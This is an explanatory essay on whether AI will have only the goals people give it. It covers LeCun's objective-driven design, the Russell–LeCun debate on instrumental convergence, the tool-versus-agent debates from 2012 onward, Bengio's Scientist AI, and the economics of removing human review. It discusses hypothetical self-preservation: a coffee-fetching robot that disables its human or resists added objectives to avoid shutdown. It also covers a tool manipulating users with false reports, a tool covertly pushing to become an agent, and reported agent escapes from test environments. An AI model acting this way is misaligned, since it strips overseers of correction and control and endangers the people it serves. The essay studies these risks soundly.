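# Yann LeCun's claim that AI will have only the goals we give it, and the economic case that AI tools become agents

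## LeCun's claim that AI will have only the goals people give it

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, argues that AI systems will pursue only the goals people give them, however intelligent they become. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. All three helped develop deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that current AI is based on. Hinton and Bengio now worry deeply about the risks of AI, but LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he does not worry "at all" that it will wipe out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). His critics reply that a machine with one goal will acquire others as means of achieving it, and that competition will push companies to build machines that act on their own.

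LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta from 2018 to 2025, according to Brown University's *Lemley Family Leadership Lecture* (2026). He is now a professor at New York University and executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup with over $1 billion in funding. He regards large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, as a dead end, and AMI Labs is working on an alternative. Much of his confidence about safety is based on that alternative.

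### Two senses of "agent"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, popularised the term "tool AI" in 2012 for an AI, such as a navigation app, that works out information or plans and displays them but leaves every action to a person. A self-driving car is an agent AI because it carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Its goal is the destination, which is the outcome its software uses to rank possible actions.

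People also use "agent" in a stronger sense, for a system that pursues goals nobody gave it. The car is not an agent in this sense, because the passenger chose the destination.

LeCun denies that AI will have goals of its own, but not that it will act. In *World Models* (2026), the slides of a lecture at Brown University, he set out "two ways to build an agentic system" and presented one as the method of AMI Labs. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost none of the agents now on the market can predict the outcome of their actions, and he called this a bad and possibly dangerous way to produce an action.

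His use of the word "tool" can therefore mislead. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview in the journal *Daedalus*, the Google executive James Manyika asked him whether AI would eventually make discoveries by itself or always remain a tool for scientists. "I think it's going to be a tool for a long time," LeCun answered. He compared the scientist to a PhD adviser who suggests a topic and tells the student to come back with something interesting, though he noted that an adviser wants the student to become autonomous in the end. He allowed that in some domains the system could run for a long time unattended. Even if the machines are better at research than their users, he said, "we will still be their boss". A research assistant who works for weeks on one broad instruction is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense. LeCun is describing an agent AI whose topic a person picks.

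### The argument from evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that intelligence does not give a machine ambitions of its own. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so it helps achieve a goal but does not supply one. Natural selection built the goals of survival and reproduction into even the simplest animal nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". Zador and LeCun write that "intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination", and they think people miss this because intelligence was a means to social dominance among our primate ancestors.

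LeCun usually supports this with a comparison of species. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he said that humans, chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a hard-wired desire to dominate because they are social animals. Orangutans, he said, are almost as smart as humans but are not social and lack this desire. But in their 2019 article, Zador and LeCun mention that male orangutans sometimes fight over females, and that male elephants, which live in looser groups than the females, often fight for dominance. They conclude that dominance-seeking correlates with testosterone more than with intelligence. That conclusion fits these animals better than a split between social and solitary species, and it supports LeCun's argument equally well.

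LeCun argues that intelligence and the desire to dominate are separate in people too. Staff are often cleverer than the politician or executive they work for, he says, and most of them do not want the top job. In a 2024 interview with TIME, he counted himself among the clever people who do not want to be anyone's boss. The interviewer objected that people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun replied that nobody would have reason to build that urge into a machine, since doing so would be stupid and "nobody would buy it anyway". If someone did build a badly behaved AI, by accident or on purpose, he said that smarter and better-behaved AIs would take it down.

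The examples show that great intelligence can exist without ambition. They do not show which combination of intelligence and ambition a developer will get, so the argument depends mainly on the premise that designers choose a machine's drives. The philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine* notes that the evolutionary reasoning implies that intelligence that evolved in a distant galaxy might threaten humanity, but intelligence made by humans would not. This holds only as long as nothing like natural selection acts on AI systems, and competition between developers might act in that way.

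LeCun does not expect designers to choose well at the first attempt. In the Fridman interview, he granted that no mathematical proof of safety is available, that AI systems will sometimes do unexpected things because a safety rule was wrong, and that people will then correct the rule. He compared this process to the development of the turbojet, which engineers made extremely reliable through decades of fine adjustment, without a general principle of turbojet safety to guide them. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"* that he repeated the comparison in Seoul in October 2026, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet.

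The comparison works if the early failures are small enough to survive and obvious enough to learn from. LeCun expects this because he thinks progress will be gradual. In his view, machines as capable as a cat will come before machines as capable as a person, and designers will learn to make safety rules along the way.

### Objective-driven AI

LeCun bases these hopes on objective-driven AI, a design he proposed in 2022. Its central part is a world model, a learned predictor that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and returns the state that would follow. The following description of one cycle of the system combines the account in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) with the slides of LeCun's Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024).

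1. A perception module turns sensor data into a compact description of the present state, s₀.
2. A person sets the task. The system represents it as a cost, C, which measures how far a state is from the target.
3. The search proposes a sequence of actions, a₀, a₁ and so on. The world model, f, predicts the states that they would bring about: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).
4. Guardrails, the built-in safety terms, add a further cost, G, to any predicted state that breaks a rule.
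5. The search tries other sequences until it finds the one with the lowest total, C(s_T) + G(s₁) + … + G(s_T), where s_T is the final state.
6. The system carries out the first action of that sequence, observes the result and plans again.

LeCun's usual example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. At the top level, the planner tries to minimize the distance to Paris and finds that getting to the airport would reduce it. Being at the airport then becomes the target for the level below, where the planner finds that it can go down to the street and take a taxi. The levels continue down to individual movements.

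A system that stopped after the fifth step and displayed the plan would be a tool AI. LeCun's design includes the sixth step, which makes it an agent AI.

LeCun argues that an objective-driven system would be safer than an LLM. He told Fridman that people who call LLMs uncontrollable are right. An LLM produces its answer word by word. Its developers can steer it through training, standing instructions and filters, but a pure LLM does not search for the answer that best meets a stated objective. An objective-driven system has to minimise an objective that people write, and they can include guardrails in it. LeCun's examples include "obey humans" and a limit on that obedience where it would hurt other humans. His assurance therefore covers a design still under development, not the LLM-based agents that companies run today. He is not alarmed by those agents either, and attributes their escapes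 from test environments in 2026 to leaky containment.

One difficulty with the design is that a guardrail applies to predicted states, so it catches a harmful plan only if the world model foresees the harm. LeCun acknowledged this problem in 2024, when he listed planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. It is also unclear how strictly the guardrails bind. He speaks of action "subject to" guardrails, as if no plan could break one. But if a guardrail is one term in a sum of penalties, the search will select a plan that breaks it whenever the gain on the task outweighs the penalty, unless the designers set the penalty too high for that to happen.

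The third difficulty concerns survival. Meta AI's account gives "damage to the agent" as an example of what the hard-wired part of the cost measures, presumably because a robot that walks into walls is of little use. But a cost on damage to oneself is a simple drive for self-preservation, which people here install on purpose, without evolution.

### The robot that fetches coffee

The main reply to LeCun is that a machine may act to preserve itself even without such a term. Self-preservation can be an instrumental goal, which a system pursues because it helps with another goal. Being at the airport is an instrumental goal for someone catching a flight, and staying switched on is one for almost every task.

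Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, put this to LeCun publicly in 2019, after LeCun posted the Scientific American article on Facebook. Ben Pace preserved the discussion in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. In Russell's model, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

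Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and p is the chance that the human switches it off first. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected value is 1 − p. If it presses the button, it gets 1. Pressing is better for every p above zero, as long as it has no downside for the robot. Russell stressed that he had included no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), a journalist asked Hinton whether a chatbot had a survival instinct. Hinton made the same point as Russell, answering that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive.

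Russell had made a stronger claim before, in a Vanity Fair interview that LeCun quoted in the thread. He said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence, and that it will kill a person who threatens it while it is fetching coffee. On Facebook, he showed that one can construct a case in which disabling a human is optimal, whereas in the interview he was talking about machines in general. Zador disputed the general claim, arguing that a real robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, so killing would rarely be its best plan. Russell defended the constructed case, so the two were largely arguing about different claims.

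LeCun had five answers.

- The robot's interest in survival ends once the coffee arrives, and one can then turn it off.
- Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
- Only someone incompetent would leave out a way to add new terms later.
- Any machine is open to physical attack.
- A second machine, built solely to neutralise the first, would win with similar computing power.

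The answer about arrival helps only with tasks that end. The discussion opened with an example from a commenter named Elliot Olds, in which an AI is told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a task with no end point. The last two answers are about containing a machine that has already gone wrong.

The safeguard terms are the serious answer. LeCun compared the worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, "but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" In the toy model, the safeguard terms work. If pressing the button carries a penalty c, pressing it is worth 1 − c, and the robot refrains whenever c is greater than p.

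But the penalty covers only the button. If the robot can also lock the door between the human and the off switch, that plan carries no penalty, and the comparison is again 1 against 1 − p. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around the switch and spare the humans, and Russell replied that this, too, is something to avoid. LeCun's design partly solves the problem because its guardrails apply to outcomes. A designer could penalize every state in which people can't switch the machine off, however the machine reached it. Someone would still have to specify that state and others like it. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that commercial pressure will bring products to market before the work is done.

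A robot that plans with its present objective also has a reason to prevent people from adding terms to that objective later. A new term that might stop the robot from fetching coffee lowers its expected reward, just as the off switch does. LeCun's later design makes the hard-wired cost immutable, which protects the guardrails from further training, but it is not obvious how that fits with his 2019 demand that people be able to change objectives quickly.

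LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hard-wired ones, citing the orangutan as evidence. This may be true of animals, but in an objective-driven planner an instrumental goal has no separate strength. The planner adopts whatever subgoals best meet its objectives, so if it is planning a trip to Paris, reaching the airport matters exactly as much as it is needed for getting there.

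Russell did not dispute the biology but thought it irrelevant, since his robot has no drive to dominate. He rejected the step from "people set the goal" to "the machine pursues only that goal". Nobody gave the robot the goal of disabling the human, so by the definition above that goal is the robot's own, even though it helps the robot get the coffee. He also rejected the premise that people will choose safe objectives. He said they choose bad ones all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years earlier. Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun considered it an ordinary correction.

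LeCun accepted that instrumental goals follow from objectives. He rejected the assumption that people clever enough to build such a machine would give it an objective with no safeguards. He also argued that the AI systems of 2019 were not autonomous, because developers trained them in advance and they then carried out the task without regard to any objective. He wrote that nobody yet had a good design for a machine that finds new strategies in the real world to meet an objective. Three years later he proposed one. Russell's argument fits objective-driven AI more closely than it fitted any system in use when he made it.

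By the end, LeCun thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change and people must change them when bad effects appear. The remaining risk was that someone would inadvertently build a machine with a bad objective that nobody can modify and enough power to threaten humanity. LeCun thought this risk was not high. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not be. Bengio added a worry that bears on the turbojet example: as agents gain power, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react.

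Neither side tried to estimate the risk. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, later made this his main criticism in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*. He argued that both sides should have asked how likely seeking power is to be optimal, or to result from training, given the real world and the objectives a machine might plausibly have.

Bengio has since moved further from LeCun's position. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he proposed building AI that seeks understanding but has no goals to pursue in the world, and using it to monitor and restrain AI systems that have such goals.

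## The 2012 debate over AI that advises and does not act

Bengio's proposal revives one from 2012, when Karnofsky argued that developers could get much of the benefit of very capable AI from systems that recommend actions and leave people to carry them out. LeCun expects people to control AI by choosing its objectives, but Karnofsky also wanted them to keep control of the actions.

The argument began as a charity review. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a small research charity co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute thought someone might soon build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it expected to be far more capable than people at every kind of thinking. It expected the AGI to maximize a utility function, a formula that scores possible states of the world. The institute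 believed the result would be catastrophic if the formula did not closely match human values, so it wanted to develop a theory of "Friendliness" that programmers could use to write a safe formula.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, declined to recommend the charity. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked its theory for making AI safe, because nobody could test the theory by experiment before switching the AI on. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, an AI that advises and does not act.

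### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program gains nothing when the user follows its advice, so it has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky thought that almost all software worked like this or easily could. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its top candidates with a score for each.

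He reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to two short sets of instructions:

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the action A that would maximize parameter P, given the existing data D | The same |
| 2 | Report A, its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well | Execute A |

For a navigation app, A is a route, D is the map and traffic data, and P might be the time saved.

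Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate scoring possible actions from carrying them out, because most existing software already does. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves considering possible actions and scoring them before taking any. If the scoring and the execution are separate parts of the code, a programmer can leave out the execution. He thought it would be a category error to say that the remaining program "wants" something. He contrasted this program with the "oracle AI" in the institute's writings, which he read as an agent that people lock in a box and force to answer questions.

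Karnofsky answered three objections. Some people had told him that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would inevitably be an agent. He doubted both claims. He thought developers could run a tool through a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and produces a better tool, and that any software able to improve itself so much would already be extremely useful as a tool.

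Others pointed out that a program needs data to score its options and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool treats its data set D as fixed and, if more data would help, can report what to collect and why. He added that developers could gradually let it collect data by itself, dropping human review of particular steps once experience had shown that they worked. This is a sensible way to run a project, but it can turn a tool into an agent over time.

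The last objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would hardly use Friendliness theory, because it would slow the project down. His remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This fairly answers the institute, whose research he was assessing, but it gives no reason to expect that tools won't become agents.

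### The conversation with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky had worked out much of this a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the record of a phone call, which Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, also joined, and of the emails that followed. In one email, Karnofsky sketched a "Google Maps AGI" in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. It has four steps:

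1. Turn the user's request into a utility function, U.
2. For every possible action a, predict the outcome from the data: o = f(a, D).
3. Calculate U(o) and keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action and its predicted consequences through an interface like a route map.

Karnofsky wrote that only the prediction function, f, would have to do anything that people and computers couldn't already do. He asked Tallinn which part worried him, and Tallinn chose f. Tallinn argued that a predictor good enough for this job would be so powerful that anyone could make a dangerous agent by connecting it to a trivial "master" program, which would repeatedly query it for what to do and then do it. His example was a master program that repeatedly queries f for which data to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere.

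Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, since it would help its user get whatever they wanted. He was more worried about a person using it to take over the world than about a runaway loop. Tallinn also predicted that groups with competing tools would be under strong pressure to reduce the time each system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky accepted this but did not think it very relevant, because he thought the first reckless owner of such a tool would probably win.

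By the end, Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about probabilities. Tallinn saw a less than 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a tool, have no harmful side effects, and never be used to create another kind of AGI. He took Karnofsky's figure to be above 99%, and Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that four parts of the pseudocode were "magical", meaning nobody had explained how they worked: understanding the user's wishes, modelling the world, searching for plans and explaining the result. He said an agent needs much the same parts, so making a tool safe would take the same kind of expertise as making an agent safe, and the institute's work would still be useful.

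An AI that only advises must still know what its user cares about in order to decide what to report. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the AI does not know that music is valuable, it may not mention the loss. It cannot avoid this problem by reporting every physical effect of a plan, because the user would never finish reading.

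The program's model of the world has to cover people as well as objects, and the program has to identify its own user in that model. Karnofsky pictured f as a copy of the human prediction method on better hardware. Yudkowsky doubted that there was one simple method to copy, since people make many of their best predictions by inventing new techniques.

Karnofsky's loop tries every possible action, but even Google Maps does not check every route. A general planner would need shortcuts, and the plan it found would depend on them as well as on U. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that at least one position requires 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that solved such problems better than humanity would have to do original research and write its own programs.

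IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A person needs a summary of that tree, and the program has to choose one. If it chooses by predicting how the person will react, the report becomes an action that the program optimizes.

Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there is no cure, that the patient will die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It gives this answer because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Scoring answers by how good the outcome is would not solve the problem, because the program might choose a false statement that leads the user to the outcome it rates highest. If it scored answers by the user's happiness, it would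 favour persuading the user to take drugs.

These failures arise only if the program selects its words by their effects. Karnofsky's tool would display its results by a fixed procedure with no goal of its own, which removes the incentive to manipulate. But when the plan is complicated, a fixed procedure may produce output that nobody understands. Yudkowsky doubted that a program that plans in an alien way could explain itself without considering which statements people would misunderstand. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* argued that speaking to someone is already an action, so planning and acting are not always separate.

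In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal precise using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. He described a program that would compute AIXI's best policy, print it and answer questions about its effects, but never carry it out. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can only optimize its own sensory input and that people could not read its model of the world. Karnofsky answered that ordinary software such as Google Maps had overcome similar difficulties.

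Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software is a tool. Computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, cars adjust the fuel mix without the driver's, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that needs their input, but in most cases getting human advice takes too much time or effort, or the advice adds too little. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that connecting Google Maps to a car's controls was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person. Yudkowsky observed that AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in maps.

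He was right about the software, but his examples are narrow systems that choose among a few actions and that engineers can test thoroughly. These examples do not show that people would give the same freedom to a machine that can plan anything. The essayist Gwern Branwen later developed the point about costs into a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016).

### Armstrong's argument

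Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a tool might recommend becoming an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anyone else. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to run the AI as an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. The plan could also do this without being explicit, by arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

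Armstrong also wrote that the tool would be "motivated" to make people turn it into an agent, and might conceal this part of its plan. This assumes what the argument sets out to prove, because a program that ranks plans has no preference about whether anyone adopts the top one unless its designers or its training gave it one. A commenter objected that a tool told to complete a finite task and stop would not create an agent, because creating one would not be stopping. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to turn it into an agent.

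That reply holds even if the AI has no hidden motive. If a company asks how to run its warehouse most cheaply, the honest answer may be to let the software place the orders. The managers can refuse, but they asked because they wanted to save money. Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more agent-like when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

The debate showed that a tool is not automatically safe. Its report can manipulate the reader, and its owner can use a good plan for a bad purpose. But this does not mean that an advanced AI must be an agent. Yudkowsky himself thought that people might build a superhuman planner whose thoughts they could read, although it would be hard. He also admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

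Requiring human approval clearly helps when a plan's harm is obvious. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong considered an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and lists two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. Anyone reading the list would reject the first plan. A harmful plan is much harder to reject when the harm lies in the thousandth line of a program or in a protein that no one can analyse.

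### Karnofsky's change of mind

By 2016, Karnofsky had lost much of his confidence in the distinction between tools and agents. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he had once taken experts' lack of interest in the institute's worries as a sign that they had strong counterarguments, and had thought this distinction was likely one of them. As he got to know AI researchers, he found that no field had really studied the question.

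Karnofsky gave more detail in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written while he worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the dangers of AI in 2014, Karnofsky saw no AI researchers respond with an argument like his. This made him doubt that the distinction between AI that advises and AI that acts was important at all.

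That is weak evidence about the distinction, since researchers who had not studied the question could easily have missed a good argument. His technical reasons are stronger. He had come to think that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. It also seemed to him extremely hard to see how systems trained by deep learning reach their results. Both points weaken his case for separating the steps. For example, a neural network can learn to go straight from a chess position to a move, without producing a list of scored alternatives that a programmer could display. Karnofsky did not abandon the tool approach, but he saw a greater risk than before that it would be infeasible.

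One of Yudkowsky's four gaps has narrowed since then. Chatbots are good at interpreting instructions. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) attributed this to chatbots being trained to imitate human language. Bengio thinks imitation is also one way an AI can pick up goals.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's Scientist AI is the most developed current version of the idea. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build it. Philanthropists contributed $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero is still building the system.

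Karnofsky's tool looks for the action that maximizes P, while Scientist AI estimates whether statements are true. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe Scientist AI as a world model that generates theories to explain data and a second component that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it to test hypotheses, and developers could use it to check the actions that AI agents propose. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). They aim for high intelligence while limiting the other two.

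The design responds to two features of current training. LLMs learn to imitate people, so they may imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then train them to give answers that people like, which rewards an answer for its effect on the reader. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes chatbots' flattery and unintended goals to this training.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how the system should work:

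1. Software converts most text into records of what people said. A claim X becomes "author A wrote X", and even "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" Only such things as direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter the data as facts.
2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement y is true, given a context x and the data D: P(y | x, D). To explain why A wrote X, it has to consider whether X is true, along with other possible explanations.
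3. Separate code decides whether to release an answer. It withholds the answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far above the odds if the system gave no answer.

The crucial rule is that training must never depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. Developers may not reward the Predictor for what happens after it answers, or even choose between saved versions by how well they perform in use. The Predictor can forecast the consequences of an action, but its training does not favour one consequence over another.

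Bengio and his co-authors prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors found at any one level of training error before training begins, and C measures how much training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C should be small because training gives no signal that leads towards such a pattern. The theorem does not provide a value for R or C, and the paper gives only requirements for converting the text, not a finished algorithm.

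The design largely answers the objection about the cheapest cure. The patient could ask how likely a particular treatment is to work, and the Predictor would return a probability without having been trained to choose it for its effect on patients. A prediction can still influence its own outcome, as when a forecast of death leads to suicide. The 2025 proposal has the system answer as if it did not exist or could not affect the world. The 2026 version lets the Predictor account for an answer's effects. If several answers would each come true if given, code that people can inspect chooses between them.

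It partly answers the objection about explanations. The system can give its reasons as sentences, each with its own probability, which are easier to check than Deep Blue's search tree. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might contain knowledge that it cannot express in words.

The safety check also faces the difficulty of stating human wishes, because people still have to specify which harms it tests for. If nobody thinks of the grandmother's music collection, the check will not protect it. The check also cannot catch a harm that the Predictor fails to predict, a weakness it shares with LeCun's guardrails.

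Other software searches for plans. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and another layer compares the forecasts with safety limits before permitting the installation. The proof covers the Predictor but not the agent that people build around it.

Tallinn's master program remains a problem too. Bengio and colleagues accepted in 2025 that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and feeding it the results of each action. They would rely on technical safeguards, security measures and the law to prevent this, much as Karnofsky relied on security measures in 2012.

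## Gwern's argument that AI agents will outcompete AI tools

If laws and security measures have to stop people from turning tools into agents, it matters how much people would gain by doing so. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents get more done because they don't wait for a person, and become more intelligent because acting helps them learn. The "want" in the title is figurative, since the demand for agents comes from customers, companies and armies.

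### Human review as the bottleneck

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about the limits of parallel computing. If engineers speed up a fraction p of a job by a factor of N and leave the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

S never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large N gets. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI. The AI's share of the work gets faster, but the human share limits the total speedup.

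As an illustration, suppose that a task takes 50 minutes of AI work and 10 minutes of human review.

| Speed of the AI | Time with review | Time without review |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 10 times faster | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 times faster | 10.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |

However fast the AI is, the job takes at least 10 minutes while the review stays. Dropping the review saves a sixth of the time with the original AI, makes the job three times as fast with the AI that is ten times faster, and makes it 21 times as fast with the fastest AI. The reviewer's pace doesn't change, so keeping the review slows the job by a larger factor as the AI gets faster.

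A company can avoid some of the delay by having the AI start the next task while someone checks the last one, and by having several reviewers work at the same time. It then has to pay more in wages, if it can find the staff. Gwern notes that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and saw signs that the workload was turning their oversight into a rubber stamp.

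In high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, a firm cannot hide the delay a human adds. Gwern points out that if a human takes up half the time of each decision, speeding up the program can never make decisions more than twice as fast. In practice, a human would take up nearly all of that time.

Gwern's example of the consequences is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012, its faulty software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the SEC, the US markets regulator. The firm lost more than $460 million. Gwern argues that such firms can't have many people in the loop, so people struggle to find a fault before the losses mount. But *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary of the case by the law firm WilmerHale, mentions 97 automated emails that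 had identified an error before the market opened. Someone could have prevented the loss by acting on these emails, without approving individual trades, but nobody did because the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them.

Human review can also make the result worse. In advanced chess, each player may consult a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the programs did most of the playing, and people who weren't grandmasters added a lot by choosing among the suggested moves. By Gwern's account, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games from around 2007. People now mostly prepare opening moves for the program to use. Chess is unusually well suited to handing decisions to a program, because the rules determine who won and a lost game harms nobody.

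Gwern adds that advice is usually a substitute for what people want. A driver wants to be at the destination, and an investor wants the money rather than a good tip that expires within microseconds. YouTube's recommendation system is one of Gwern's examples of an agent replacing a tool. The company moved from predicting the next video a user would watch to reinforcement learning, which accounts for how each recommendation affects what the user does later. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said the system could lead users "toward a different state". The gain came from influencing people, and critics of such systems worry about that influence.

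### When review still pays

Amdahl's law gives the cost of review but not its benefit. Review is worth its cost when

q × c × L > R,

where q is the chance of a serious error, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, L is the loss from an error and R is the cost of the review, including the delay. Suppose that the AI makes a serious error in 1% of tasks, the reviewer catches half of them and each review costs $20. Review then pays only if an error would cost more than $4,000. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the loss has to exceed $40,000.

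Tools should therefore last longest where mistakes do serious harm and a person can recognise them in time, as in approving a bridge design or a risky operation. They should disappear first where decisions are small, frequent and easy to reverse, such as sorting email. As AI becomes more reliable, agents should replace tools in higher-stakes decisions too.

An AI that is reliable on each step can still be unreliable on a whole task. Liang calculates that an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 independent steps without an error only 37% of the time. People who give AI longer tasks may therefore still benefit from checking it occasionally, even as it improves. In Liang's simulations, a much more capable AI cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but total effort still grew in proportion to the size of the task. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality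 follows from the model's assumptions, one of which is that people have to inspect the output. Where software can check the result, as with a mathematical proof or a program with good tests, R falls and c may rise.

The share of errors that people catch may also fall. Gwern compares reviewers to drivers who follow their GPS and lose the ability to notice a bad route. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) add in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that companies which automate junior jobs stop training the experts who would later do the reviewing. If c drops from 50% to 5% in the example, the loss at which review pays for itself rises from $4,000 to $40,000. A tenfold improvement in the AI would raise it by the same amount. Either change gives the company a reason to stop reviewing, but only the second makes the AI safer. Using a second AI as the reviewer may not help much, because the two may share blind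 spots, as Catalini and colleagues warn.

Their main point is that a company that uses unchecked AI keeps the savings, while other people may bear much of the damage. If the company in the example bore only a tenth of each loss, it would review only when the total loss exceeded $40,000, even though review would be worthwhile for society above $4,000. Liability law can correct this by making the company pay for the rest of the loss.

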